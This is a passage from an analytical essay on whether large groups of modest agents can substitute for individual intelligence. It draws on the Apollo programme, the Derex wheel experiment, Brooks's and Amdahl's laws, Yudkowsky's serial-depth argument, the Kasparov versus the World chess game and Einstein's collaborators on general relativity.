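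Test crews fired each stage on the ground before workers assembled the complete rocket, so a fault usually showed up in a part whose makers could find and fix it. Like Hora's sub-assemblies, a stage that had passed its tests stayed finished while work continued on the rest of the rocket.

Testing also helped where theory was weak. In early versions of the F-1, the first-stage engine, combustion sometimes became so unstable that it destroyed the engine. The engineers could not work out from existing theory how to prevent this, so they tried one design after another for the injector, the plate that sprays propellant into the combustion chamber. They set off small bombs inside running engines to see whether the disturbance died away. After about 2,000 full-scale tests, they had an injector with which combustion reliably became stable again.

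The first complete Saturn V flew successfully in November 1967 with all three stages live, which suggests that the rocket was close to decomposable. But its parts were not fully independent. On the second flight, the engines' thrust, the fluid in the propellant lines and the rocket's structure began to vibrate together, shaking the whole vehicle lengthwise. The vibration had not appeared when the engines were on the test stand, because it depended on how the parts affected one another in flight. Engineers corrected it by putting pockets of helium in the lines to act as shock absorbers.

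A mismatch between specifications caused the explosion on Apollo 13 in 1970. North American had told the supplier of an oxygen tank to make its heater work with the 65-volt supply at the launch site. The supplier changed the heater but kept safety switches designed for 28 volts. Each organisation understood its own part well enough, but nobody at either company or at NASA noticed the mismatch. The switches fused shut during a ground procedure before the flight, and the heater then damaged the wiring inside the tank.

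### Who saw the whole rocket

NASA employed people specifically to look for faults of this kind. George Mueller, who took over its Office of Manned Space Flight in 1963, set up five offices at headquarters and the same five at the main field centres. They covered programme control, systems engineering, testing, reliability and quality, and flight operations. Apollo11Space's *Apollo Program Management* calls this the five-box structure. It gave a systems engineer in Washington a counterpart in Alabama or Texas.

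Systems engineers were responsible for how the parts worked together. They divided the permitted weight among the parts, kept track of the specifications for how parts connected, and decided which contractor had to give way when two contractors' needs conflicted. They knew about more of the rocket than the people designing valves did, but in much less detail. For most purposes they could treat a stage as a mass, a thrust, a set of connections and a record of test results. On Simon's account, this kind of aggregate knowledge should be enough for a nearly decomposable system.

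NASA's most important choice about how to divide the mission came in 1962, when it decided that a small lander would leave its mother ship in lunar orbit and return to it afterwards. The alternatives were to fly a single large craft to the Moon and land it whole, or to have crews assemble one in Earth orbit. John Houbolt, an engineer at one of NASA's research centres, had campaigned for the lander against considerable resistance. The lander never had to survive a return through the Earth's atmosphere, so Grumman could make it very light and design it for the Moon alone.

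Houbolt deserves much of the credit for the decision, but he didn't have to design the lander or the rocket to see the advantage. Other engineers had studied the same idea, and NASA compared the options for about a year before it chose. A handful of able specialists could estimate the weight, cost and risk of each plan well enough to rank them, and none of them had to understand the entire machine as a chief designer would.

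### What the Moon landing proves

Apollo is strong evidence for the weak reading of the substitution claim, which covers only some problems. It is hard to believe that all 400,000 people who worked on it were exceptional, because NASA and its contractors needed too many people to hire only geniuses. ERE's *Recruiting for Apollo* reports that they needed every engineer and scientist they could find, that most recruits were young with little experience, and that the engineers in Mission Control were 28 on average at the time of the first landing.

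But these recruits were modest agents only in relation to the whole rocket. Most of the people who designed its parts were trained engineers with a shared mathematical language and methods that had taken generations to develop. The evidence is therefore about large numbers of capable specialists and can't be extended to much weaker agents.

The engineers also inherited the physics they needed. Isaac Newton published the laws of motion and gravity that determined the path to the Moon in his 1687 *Principia*, and Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation relating a rocket's fuel to its change in speed in 1903. Apollo's planners could therefore calculate roughly how much propellant the journey would take. Thousands of difficult problems remained, but none required a new theory of motion. If the existing theory had been missing, it is not clear that dividing the work would have helped anyone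 find it.

The programme also employed some exceptional engineers, such as Wernher von Braun, who led the development of the Saturn V and had worked on large rockets since the 1930s. We cannot rerun the programme without such people, so we cannot tell how much its success depended on them. The same is true of a successful company with a few brilliant designers. However much these engineers contributed, Apollo does show that others with no grasp of the whole could do an enormous amount of demanding work well.

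### Improving a device without understanding it

Some evidence suggests that nobody needs to understand a device to improve it. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* covers a 2019 experiment by Maxime Derex and three colleagues. They wanted to test whether complex tools such as bows arise from many small improvements that people keep because they work, without knowing why.

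Their device was a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. It had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide to any of 12 positions. Two things determined its speed. Weights close to the axle made the wheel easier to spin, while moving some of them outwards could shift its centre of mass and give it a better start. The fastest wheels balanced these two effects.

French university students worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts to make the wheel faster and earned money based on the result. Everyone except the first in each chain saw the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. Afterwards, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether their speeds would be the same.

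In the 14 chains that passed on only arrangements and speeds, the results were:

| | First person in the chain | Fifth person in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed on the last attempt | 123.6 metres an hour | 145.7 metres an hour |
| Average understanding score out of ten | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The maximum speed was about 154 metres an hour, so the chains closed roughly 70% of the gap between the first person's wheel and the best possible wheel. Understanding scores did not improve and were never much above the 3.3 out of ten that random guessing would give.

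In another 14 chains, the students could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Most inherited theories were wrong or covered only one of the two effects, and students who received a partial theory mainly explored the arrangements it recommended. They came to understand that effect better and the other worse.

However, the search was small. Four weights with 12 positions each give 20,736 arrangements, and only two physical properties mattered. Derex and his colleagues considered this a cautious test, since a real bow is much harder to understand than the wheel. But the simplicity weakens the evidence for the substitution claim, because it made the wheel easier to improve by trial. A chain of students might completely fail to improve a device with hundreds of interacting parts.

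The experimenters had also divided the task themselves. They chose the spokes, the weights and the permitted positions, so the students only had to adjust a given design, and they supplied a precise speed after nearly every attempt. No individual got the 25 attempts that a chain of five people had, so the experiment can't show that five people did better than one person would have done with as many attempts.

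The anthropologist Olivier Morin, who was not involved in the experiment, praised it but told Scientific American that imperfect understanding differs from no understanding. Learners "do not tinker at random", he said, and the students avoided changes that would have made the wheel worse in both respects. Their intuitions guided their search even though they could not explain the result. Derex's team accepts that intelligence plays some role and disagrees with Morin mostly about how much.

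### Whether trial and error can find the division

Simon thought that trial and error could in principle explain all problem solving, even the most insightful, and that people differ in how well they choose what to try. Complex forms in nature can arise from random combinations, with no designer, because the stable ones last long enough to become parts of something larger. If he is right, a group of modest agents could make up for choosing poorly by trying more ways to divide the task.

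How many more they would have to try depends on the problem. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* argues that small differences in ability compound. If a weaker programmer's plan has twice as many steps and each step takes him twice as long, the project takes four times as long. Large projects have many levels of planning, and doubling the steps at each of five levels would multiply the work by 32.

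The essay illustrates the point with a puzzle. Two cyclists 20 miles apart ride towards each other, each at 10 miles an hour, while a fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. To find how far the fly travels, a solver can add up the lengths of its infinitely many trips, or notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles.

This account of why planning takes ability is plausible, although the essay's multipliers are illustrative rather than measured. The essay also leaves out that a group needs only one member to find the short solution to the fly puzzle, since anyone can recognise it once it's pointed out. A poor plan for a rocket, however, may look sensible until several companies have spent years building parts that don't fit.

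The time and money a trial takes therefore matter more than the number of possible divisions. Suppose there are 10,000 plausible ways to divide a job and a team can test one in a day. A hundred teams could test them all in 100 days without any special insight. If testing a division means building a complete Moon rocket, nobody will test more than a few, since even the Saturn V flew only 13 times.

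Engineers can get around this by making most of their trials on parts. Math Blog, in an essay arguing that people overrate genius, cites the atomic bomb project of the Second World War. Its staff made more than 20,000 usable castings of explosive while developing one component, and the first complete bomb then worked on its first test. This took a great deal of trial and error, as the essay says, but physicists had first worked out which component they needed and what it had to do. The castings are therefore evidence about how to solve the parts of a task rather than how to divide it into parts.

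Apollo combined selection over a long period with deliberate design. By 1961, engineers had been building large rockets for more than two decades. They already knew from missiles how to divide a rocket into engines, tanks, guidance and payload, and earlier failures had shown them which arrangements worked. For new choices, such as the separate lander, specialists could compare a few candidates on paper.

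Dividing the work of building rockets seems to have required able engineers with a broad view, but it does not seem to have required any one of them to grasp the whole. Engineers could work out much of the division by trial and selection, because parts gave clear results on a test stand and each generation could inherit the divisions that had worked. A group without those advantages would depend much more on someone who could see in advance how to divide the problem, and that person might have to be far more able than anyone working on the parts.

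## What coordination and sequence cost

Apollo's contractors could work separately most of the time, but they still had to agree on voltages and bolt positions, and nobody could test an engine until it was built. Premise 3 of the argument for numbers fails if reaching these agreements takes more effort than the extra people contribute. Premise 4 fails if so many steps have to wait for earlier ones that the group runs out of time.

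### The number of conversations

Much of the thinking about the effort of coordination comes from software. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks drew on his experience managing the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system. Managers measured the size of a job in man-months, and Brooks thought this misled them because it implies that twelve people can do in one month what one person does in twelve. That is true of reaping wheat, where the workers don't need to talk to one another, but not even roughly true of writing an operating system.

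If everyone in a group of n people must coordinate with everyone else, the number of pairs is:

n(n − 1)/2

A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 channels of communication, because each person has n − 1 colleagues and each channel connects two people. Ten people have 45 channels and 100 people have 4,950, so a tenfold increase in staff brings a 110-fold increase in channels. If each pair needs to talk for half an hour a week, a member of the group of ten spends four and a half hours a week talking, while a member of the group of 100 spends nearly 50 and has no time left for other work.

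New people also need training, which takes time from those who already know the job. Brooks imagines three programmers with a four-month task who take two months to finish what should have been the first month's work. Nine man-months of work remain and there are two months left, so the manager adds two people. If one of the original three spends a month training them, only two people make progress that month. Five trained people then face at least seven man-months of work with one month to go. They also have to redivide the job into five parts, which wastes some finished work and lengthens testing. Brooks reckons the project ends up as late as if nobody had joined.

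He summed this up in what became known as Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later, and admitted that he was "oversimplifying outrageously". The Jargon File's *Brooks's Law*, an entry in a dictionary of programmers' slang, calls it "not the whole story" and refers readers to the "bazaar" style of open-source development. Brooks's count applies to people whose parts all affect one another, whereas thousands of volunteers can look for faults in the same program because someone who finds one needs to tell only the person who maintains that part.

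### What a hierarchy saves and loses

Most organisations avoid having everyone talk to everyone. If 100 people form ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, there are 45 channels within each team and 45 among the leaders, or 495 in total. That is a tenth of the 4,950 channels needed for everyone to talk to everyone. A strict chain of command, in which people talk only to their boss and their own subordinates, needs just 99, the fewest that can connect 100 people.

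The drawback is that information passes through more people, and each manager shortens it. Suppose each of the 100 people writes a page a week and each team leader condenses ten pages into one. The director reads ten pages instead of 100 and never sees what the leaders left out. According to Simon, this does little harm in a nearly decomposable system, because the summaries contain what the other teams need.

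Summarizing does more harm when a detail that is minor to one team matters to another. The mismatched voltages in Apollo 13's oxygen tank mattered only in combination, so a manager could reasonably have left either out of a summary. A hierarchy works poorly when nobody can tell beforehand which details will interact.

It also creates queues. If one director has to answer every question that crosses a team boundary, the group can settle those questions only as fast as she can answer them, however many people are asking.

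### Process loss and conflicting interests

The psychologist Ivan Steiner proposed in 1972 that a group's actual productivity equals its potential productivity minus "process loss". Potential productivity is what the group would achieve if it used its members' abilities perfectly. He attributed the loss to poor coordination and to members trying less hard in a group than they would alone.

Laughlin's rule-finding groups seem to have suffered from process loss, since they did worse than the best of four people working alone. But groups can also exceed the potential calculated from their members' solo work, as did the trios that deciphered Laughlin's letter code and the marmosets tested in groups.

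Coordination takes more work when members want different things. A contractor who has fallen behind may hide it, and a scientist who wants the credit for a discovery may keep a useful result to herself. Other members then have to check what they are told, draw up contracts and settle disputes. Workers in an ant colony largely share their interests, so they avoid much of this work.

In *Humans best judge how much to cooperate when facing hard problems*, Guazzini, Stefanelli and colleagues (2019) studied 216 students in a game that rewarded free-riding. The students played alone or in groups of three, six or twelve. Each problem was a random draw with a known chance of success, from 90% for the easiest to 10% for the hardest. When players who chose to cooperate succeeded, the whole group shared the points equally. Players who refused to cooperate received the same share and could also gamble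 on a private prize of up to ten points, with larger prizes harder to win.

The researchers used a computer simulation to find the rate of cooperation that would earn a player the most. The students cooperated much less than that on easy problems and in small groups, but came close to it on the hardest problems or when all twelve players were in one group.

The scoring may partly explain why people cooperated well on the hardest problems. On the easiest problems, a player who went alone and chose the best gamble could expect about 3.5 extra points per round. On the hardest, he could expect at most 0.1, so he had little temptation to go alone. Hard problems outside the experiment often offer a larger reward for going alone, as a firm may earn a fortune from a difficult discovery it keeps to itself.

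### When more workers produce less

Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, has a formula that includes both queues and conversations. In *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (Gunther, 2008), he considers how much work N processors do compared with one. With a and b as the two costs, the answer is:

N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

The first coefficient, a, represents waiting for something that only one processor can use at a time. The second, b, represents keeping information consistent across all the processors. It multiplies N(N − 1), which is twice Brooks's number of channels, and Gunther compares this part of the formula to Brooks's law, with people in place of processors. If both coefficients are zero, 100 workers do 100 times the work of one.

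Suppose a is 0.05 and b is 0.0001, so each conversation reduces the group's output very little. The table shows that output as a multiple of one worker's, with and without this reduction.

| Workers | Waiting only (b = 0) | Waiting and conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 14.5 | 13.5 |
| 97 | 16.7 | 14.4 |
| 200 | 18.3 | 13.4 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 6.6 |

When coordination and sequence both limit the work, output peaks at about 97 workers, who together do the work of 14. The peak occurs where N equals the square root of (1 − a)/b. Beyond that, each new worker takes up more of the others' time than he contributes, and a group of 1,000 does slightly less than a group of ten.

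Better organisation can reduce b. If a hierarchy cut b to a tenth, the best size would rise to about 308 workers, but their combined output would rise only to 17.8 times one worker's. Most of the remaining loss comes from waiting, and the hierarchy might well increase waiting by sending more questions through the same few managers.

These values of a and b are illustrations, and real ones vary from group to group. Gunther derives the formula from a model of machines that queue for a single repairman, in the case where they all break down at once. People who need the same manager at different times would lose less time than the formula predicts. The formula measures how much work a group does, so it can't show whether any member can do the hardest part.

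### Work that has to happen in order

If conversations take no time, Gunther's formula becomes Amdahl's law, which describes how far a job's sequential part limits the gain from adding workers. Suppose a job takes one worker 20 hours, and one of those hours goes to steps that can't be shared. A hundred workers can finish the other 19 hours of work in 0.19 hours. The whole job then takes 1.19 hours, so 100 workers are about 16.8 times as fast as one. Even a million workers would still need the one hour, so no group can be more than 20 times as fast as one worker.

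In general, if a fraction s of the job is sequential, N workers take a fraction s + (1 − s)/N of the time that one worker takes. They are therefore faster by a factor of:

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, this approaches 1/s. If half the job is sequential, even an unlimited workforce can only double the speed.

The computer designer Gene Amdahl (1967) made the argument without equations, defending the single fast processor against predictions that the future lay in connecting many slower ones. About 40% of the instructions computers executed were housekeeping, such as moving data around, which seemed to have to run in sequence. Amdahl thought that a specialised machine might halve this share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. On those figures, adding processors could make a computer only five to seven times as fast.

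Two decades later, *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported much better results from a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. The sequential share of three programs was between 0.4% and 0.8%, so Amdahl's law would limit them to a speed-up of roughly 110 to 200. Gustafson's team measured speed-ups of 1,021 for calculating stress in a beam, 1,020 for simulating waves and 1,016 for simulating an unstable fluid.

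Gustafson's team had given the larger machine larger problems, so their results did not contradict the law. Engineers with more processors usually divide the beam into smaller pieces to get a more detailed answer in the same time, rather than the same answer sooner. The extra detail adds mostly parallel work, while the sequential part stays about the same size. If a machine with 100 processors spends 5% of its time on sequential steps, then by Gustafson's method of counting, it does about 95 times as much work as one processor could in that time.

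Larger groups of people also take on larger problems, but as with the ten therapists, getting more done doesn't show that numbers can replace intelligence. If the problem is to explain one strange measurement, giving the group a thousand measurements to explain would keep everyone busy but wouldn't explain the original one any sooner.

### Work and span

Amdahl's law divides a job into a part that is entirely sequential and a part that is entirely shareable. Most jobs don't divide so cleanly, so computer scientists use two measures. The *work* is the total number of steps. The *span*, or serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of steps that each depend on the one before.

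A group needs at least as many rounds as the span, and at least as many as the work divided by the number of workers. If no worker stands idle while a step is ready, the group needs at most the sum of those two numbers. Dividing the work by the span therefore shows roughly how many workers a job can usefully employ.

Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions. A person who keeps a running total has to do them one after another, so the span is also 1,023. But 512 people could each add one pair, then 256 of them could add pairs of the results, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. The work is the same, but the span is about a hundredth as long. A long chain may therefore reflect the method someone chose, and a better method may shorten it, though finding one can take insight.

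For some tasks, nobody knows a way to shorten the chain of steps. One example is to start with a number, square it, keep only the remainder after dividing by some very large number, square that remainder, and repeat. Each squaring needs the previous result, and there is no known shortcut without the factors of the divisor. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle that required about 80 trillion such squarings, and he expected it to last 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after running one processor core for about three and a half years. He could have solved it sooner with a faster core, but adding a thousand more cores would hardly have helped.

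Theory also suggests that some long chains are unavoidable. A single computer can solve what computer scientists call P-complete problems in a reasonable time. One such problem is working out the output of a large circuit in which each component waits for signals from earlier ones. If a reasonable number of processors could solve any P-complete problem in very few rounds, the same would be true of every problem that one computer can solve in a reasonable time. Decades of searching have produced no such method, and most researchers believe that none exists, though nobody has proved it.

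### Yudkowsky's argument from serial causal depth

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applies similar reasoning to the whole history of technology in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a report on how quickly an AI that could improve itself might do so. He argues that the main difference between the 21st century and the 11th is time, by which he means the ability of events to happen one after another. He calls this resource "serial causal depth". People could not have invented jet planes at the same time as the internal combustion engine, and someone had to discover electricity before anyone could invent the transistor.

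Yudkowsky cites the chipmaker Intel as evidence. Intel spent about 17% of its sales on research and development, so doubling its number of researchers would have been hard but possible. It didn't double them to produce new generations of chips twice as fast. Yudkowsky infers that Intel expected its largest future gains to come from discoveries that depended on its current ones. If all the discoveries had been available at once, twice as many researchers could have found them in half the time.

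Carl Shulman, another researcher on the future of AI, suggested in comments on a draft that Intel might also wait because it expected to build on discoveries made elsewhere. In that case, progress would still be sequential, but the steps would be spread across many companies and universities. Intel's hiring would then be weak evidence of how much of its own research had to happen in order.

Intel might have had other reasons not to double its staff. The extra researchers would have needed training and coordination, and they might have been less able than the existing ones. Each generation of chips also has to sell for long enough to pay for its factories. The example shows that Intel didn't think a faster schedule was worth the money, but it is weaker evidence that more people could not have produced one.

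Yudkowsky illustrates the limit on human groups by comparing people with computers. If people had talked for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, the longest possible conversation would contain about a trillion remarks. A 2013 processor can carry out about a hundred trillion operations in a row in one day. Each operation is far simpler than a remark, but no number of people talking could complete a task that needs that many steps in sequence.

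However, a computation can be impressive without taking many steps in sequence. Yudkowsky cites the "hundred-step rule" from neuroscience. A human neuron can fire only about 100 times a second, so anything the brain does in one second takes at most about 100 steps in a row, though billions of neurons may take part. People can recognise a friend's face in less than a second. In this case, a huge number of simple parts makes up for the short sequence, provided that they have the right connections.

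A long chain of steps doesn't automatically favour a more intelligent mind over a crowd, since the single mind also has to take the steps in order. It has an advantage if it takes each step faster or sees a shorter route, like the solver who notices how long the two cyclists will take to meet. The advantage is smaller when the delay comes from outside the mind. Yudkowsky remarks that astronomers who thought twice as fast might just be twice as frustrated about the shortage of telescope time. But he also observes that most laboratories close at night while their researchers sleep, which suggests that in most fields thinking takes longer than waiting for equipment.

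Yudkowsky believes that science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists, and that progress was no faster between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite a vast increase in the number of scientists. He admits that this is an outsider's impression of most of the fields concerned. He considers several explanations, including serial depth and the possibility that the problems are getting harder, but he finds the way people organise and fund science the most plausible. So even on his view, much of the poor return from adding scientists could come from coordination rather than sequence, and a better-organised group might avoid it.

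### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played one game over the internet against anyone who wanted to take part. Microsoft's *Kasparov to Play Internet Chess Tournament on MSN* (1999) announced a "world team" of people of every skill level, who would vote on each move with guidance from young experts. Kasparov played White, which gave him the advantage of moving first.

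Krush and Regan (1999) explain in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* that the organisers posted a move by Kasparov every other day at three in the afternoon, New York time. The World Team had until nine the next morning to vote, and the reply with the most votes became its move. The game began on 21 June and lasted four months. Microsoft counted more than three million visitors from more than 75 countries, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move.

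Microsoft appointed four leading players aged 14 to 19 as coaches, and each recommended a move independently. Marko and Haworth, who both took part, estimate in *The Kasparov-World Match* (1999) that 90% to 95% of voters saw only these recommendations. The rest gathered on an online bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became regular, respected analysts.

One of the coaches, 15-year-old Irina Krush, did much more than the job required. At move 10 she proposed a queen move that she had found on an old pocket chess set and studied for more than a week. According to The Independent's *Chess* column, the two girls among the coaches supported it and the two boys did not. The move narrowly won the vote, and Kasparov later called it a great move. From then until move 50, the World played Krush's recommendation every time.

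The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, attributes the team's strength to Krush's coordination. She collected ideas from the bulletin board and from grandmasters who wrote to her, and put them into a public analysis tree, a record of possible moves, replies and refutations, where analysts could see which lines others had ruled out. In Brooks's terms, 5,000 people communicating in pairs would need about 12.5 million connections, but they need only 5,000 if everyone consults the same document. Nielsen contrasts this with an earlier game in which Anatoly Karpov, a former world champion, easily beat an online crowd that lacked such a system.

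Kasparov said that he had never put so much effort into a game, and according to Nielsen he often couldn't tell who was winning. The World still had good chances of a draw after 50 moves. Then its coordination began to fail:

- At move 51, the bulletin board's analysts preferred a king move, but a weaker pawn move narrowly won the vote. Some people claimed to have rigged it by voting many times. Microsoft said that this was impossible, until a participant demonstrated the method by single-handedly giving an absurd queen sacrifice 5% of the vote at move 53.
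- At move 52, Krush and most of the bulletin board wanted one king move. Two other coaches recommended a different one, which won by a small majority and cost the World valuable time.
- At move 54, the World advanced a pawn on Krush's own advice. Marko and Haworth identify this as the move that lost the game, and analysis in 1999 suggested that a queen move would have held the draw.
- At move 58, Krush received Kasparov's move late, so the organisers didn't post her recommendation in time. The voters chose a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly.

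The World resigned after 62 moves. Even after the mistake at move 54, Kasparov would have needed a very long and precise sequence to win against the best defence, and he did not find it in his first analysis after the game.

### How much the game proves

Yudkowsky uses the game to estimate how well people's thinking combines. He says the World Team played far better than its best individual members, but its 5,000 brains, with roughly 10¹⁸ synapses between them, lost to one brain with 10¹⁴. He blames the way people have to communicate. A player who had analysed a position thoroughly could only describe her understanding in words, not copy it into a hundred other heads.

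Comparing synapses greatly overstates the size of Kasparov's opposition. Nearly all of the 5,000 voters were choosing among moves that a few experts had already analysed. If 20 people did most of the serious thinking, the ratio of brains was about 20 to one, rather than 5,000 to one. Yudkowsky accepts that many participants were too weak to contribute much, but suggests that such waste is typical of large human efforts. That may be true, but a crowd in which most people contribute almost nothing is poor evidence of what happens when thousands really work on a problem.

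According to Nielsen, Kasparov also consulted other strong players and chess programs, and made extensive use of the World Team's public discussions. He could read his opponents' plans while they knew nothing of his. In a note added to his report, Yudkowsky conceded that this weakens the evidence "substantially".

Voting was a further handicap that had little to do with the group's intelligence. A chess plan takes several moves to carry out, and a crowd that votes on each move separately can start one plan and continue with another. The World avoided this for 40 moves by following Krush. When it stopped following her, at moves 51 and 52, the better-informed minority lost the vote. If the World had left the decisions to its regular analysts, it would probably have played those two moves better, though it might still have made the mistake at move 54.

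The game is therefore weak evidence that a large group can't match one superior mind, but it is also weaker evidence for large groups than its publicity suggested. One commenter on Nielsen's essay, a strong amateur, put Krush 300 to 400 rating points below Kasparov. The same commenter put Alexander Khalifman, a grandmaster who worked closely with her, about 150 below Kasparov. Under the standard rating formula, a player 300 to 400 points weaker than Kasparov would expect to score only 9% to 15% of the points against him. The World came close to a draw, so Krush gained a good deal from the help.

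Part of that gain probably came from the slow pace. The same commenter said he could beat players rated 1,000 points below him without looking at the board, but found them much harder to beat at one move a day, when they could consult books and move the pieces around. He thought three ordinary grandmasters analysing together would be favourites against Kasparov under those conditions. Another commenter, who had voted in the game, recalled that by move 18 he rarely looked at anyone's suggestions but Krush's.

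Nielsen replied that many people had made small contributions and a fair number had made significant ones, all channelled through Krush. Her own account partly supports him. She credits a grandmaster outside her circle with first proposing the World's 15th move, and says an email from Khalifman corrected her analysis and made her take the eventual 16th move more seriously. But Khalifman was a grandmaster too, and won a world championship while the game was in progress. The game mainly shows that a dozen or so experts, each somewhat weaker than Kasparov, could nearly equal him when one of them organised their work. It gives no reason to think that 5,000 ordinary players could have done so without them.

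## Deriving physics, and ideas no member can grasp

Krush's helpers could all follow her analysis because they already knew how to play chess. A scientific discovery may depend on an idea that nobody has had yet, so it is harder to see how anyone could divide the work beforehand.

Astronomers met both kinds of problem in the orbit of Mercury. The planet's closest point to the Sun shifts by about 575 seconds of arc a century (a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree). The pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 of them, and astronomers could calculate each planet's share separately, much as de Prony's staff divided the work on their tables. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier suggested that an undiscovered planet caused the rest. Observers could divide the search for it too, but they looked for decades without success. The rest of the shift occurs because Newton's law of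 gravity is slightly wrong. A larger team could have measured the discrepancy more precisely, but that would not have told them what law should replace Newton's.

### The argument from representations

Adding members can't help a group if none of them can form or learn a representation that the problem requires. Yudkowsky makes this argument through an imaginary critic, who says that chimpanzees would probably still not understand linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, after a million years, even if brain implants passed skills directly from one chimpanzee to another. Yudkowsky adds that people can grasp some concepts, such as the number thirty-seven, that chimpanzees cannot represent at all.

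One reply is that human minds are universal, meaning that any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable. Yudkowsky takes this idea from Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002). It resembles the principle in computer science that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and apparently any physical system, including a brain. An immortal person who never got bored could therefore simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape, even without being able to understand linear algebra.

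Yudkowsky accepts that this is possible in principle, but says the person still wouldn't understand linear algebra. The representations suited to the subject would be on the tape, not in the person's brain. An immortal mouse would also count as universal by this standard, so it is too weak to determine which minds can think about what.

Yudkowsky's answer doesn't show that a crowd with a tape would fail, because it may not matter to a group where the understanding is as long as the right answer comes out. But the crowd would be executing a superior mind's program, so the intelligence would be somebody else's, and the work would be extremely slow. By Yudkowsky's figures, a brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second. If all eight billion people alive each did one operation a second, without resting or waiting for one another, they would need about two weeks to simulate one second of von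 Neumann's thought and more than 140 years to simulate an hour.

However, people often learn concepts they could never have invented. In 1758 the English mathematician Francis Maseres argued that algebra would be better off without negative numbers, which schoolchildren now learn to use. If one person in a billion can invent a concept and most others can learn it, the group needs only one inventor. Thousands of students learn general relativity every year, so people can grasp it, but it remains an open question whether people of ordinary professional ability could have invented it.

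### What Einstein took from others

Einstein was himself a modest agent for part of the problem, because he didn't know the mathematics it required. In Newton's theory, a single number at each point describes the gravitational field. Einstein's approach came to need ten, and he wanted equations relating them to matter that would keep the same form in every system of coordinates. In 1912 he went to Marcel Grossmann, a friend from his student days who had become a professor of mathematics in Zurich, and told him that he would go crazy without help.

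*Marcel Grossmann and his contribution to the general theory of relativity* (2013) reconstructs what Grossmann did, partly from a notebook in which Einstein wrote his friend's name beside two of the key formulas:

- He recognised that a calculus published in 1901 by two Italian mathematicians, Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita, was the right tool, and extended it for the new theory.
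- He proved that Einstein's equation for the balance of energy and momentum held in all coordinates.
- He showed Einstein the Riemann tensor, a mathematical object that describes curvature, as a source of possible equations for gravity.

The two men even considered a simplified version of the correct equations, but rejected it because it conflicted with what Einstein then believed about weak gravitational fields. In 1913 they published a theory that had every element of general relativity except the correct field equations.

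Several others contributed. *Einstein was no lone genius* (Janssen and Renn, 2015) describes the role of Michele Besso, an engineer and another old friend. He and Einstein calculated in 1913 that the new theory explained only 18 of Mercury's missing 43 seconds of arc. Besso also warned Einstein that the theory failed in rotating coordinates. Einstein ignored the warning, and discovered two years later that Besso was right.

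Once Einstein had the correct equations in November 1915, he worked out Mercury's orbit quickly by adapting calculations he had done with Besso. Janssen writes in *Einstein and Besso* that their earlier work would have justified making Besso a co-author of the Mercury paper, which doesn't mention him. The Viennese physicist Friedrich Kottler had supplied part of the formalism, and Gunnar Nordström of Finland had developed a rival theory. Einstein learned more about his own theory by reworking Nordström's with the young Dutch physicist Adriaan Fokker.

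The mathematician David Hilbert came closest to finding the equations independently. Einstein lectured to him and his colleagues in Göttingen in the summer of 1915, after which Hilbert began work on the problem. He presented a paper with essentially the same equations on 20 November, five days before Einstein presented his. But historians later found printer's proofs of Hilbert's paper, stamped 6 December, that lack the explicit equations. Sauer (1998) concludes in *The Relativity of Discovery* that Einstein cannot have got the last step from Hilbert's paper. According to *From the Berlin "Entwurf" Field Equations to the Einstein Tensor II* (2012), Hilbert rewrote the paper before it appeared in March 1916, months after Einstein's.

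*Einstein, Hilbert and Equations of Gravitation* disputes this, because somebody had cut off part of the proofs and the missing piece could have contained the equations. The dispute matters more for who deserves credit than for whether many modest agents can replace individual intelligence, since Hilbert was among the ablest mathematicians alive and started from a theory that Einstein had spent years developing.

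The history therefore suggests that a discovery of this kind can be at least partly divided. Grossmann could work on the mathematics without settling what it meant physically, and Besso could test a theory he hadn't invented. But the group was a handful of highly trained people, and Einstein had chosen the problem, worked on it for eight years and decided which suggestions to use. No one knows whether the others would have found the theory without him.

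The group may also have had the means to succeed sooner. By August 1913 it had come across the right mathematical objects, and Besso had noticed a serious flaw in the theory it preferred. If Einstein had listened, he might have saved two years. But Janssen and Renn argue that developing the flawed theory taught him how to interpret the correct equations, and *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?* (2023) also treats the 1913 theory as a crucial step towards the final one.

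### Discoveries that several people make

If many people could have made a discovery, its first discoverer was not essential. The sociologist Robert Merton tested this idea in 1961 by studying "multiples", discoveries that two or more people make independently. Of the 264 multiples he and Elinor Barber examined, 179 involved two people, 51 involved three, and two involved nine. Merton concluded that multiples are the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries seem to have a single discoverer only because others stopped work when they saw the result in print.

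Merton still thought that genius mattered. He argued that a genius does the work of a considerable number of other scientists. By his count, the physicist Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32 multiples, which involved 30 other scientists in all. This is a rare attempt to estimate how many scientists it would take to replace a genius, and thirty would be fairly few.

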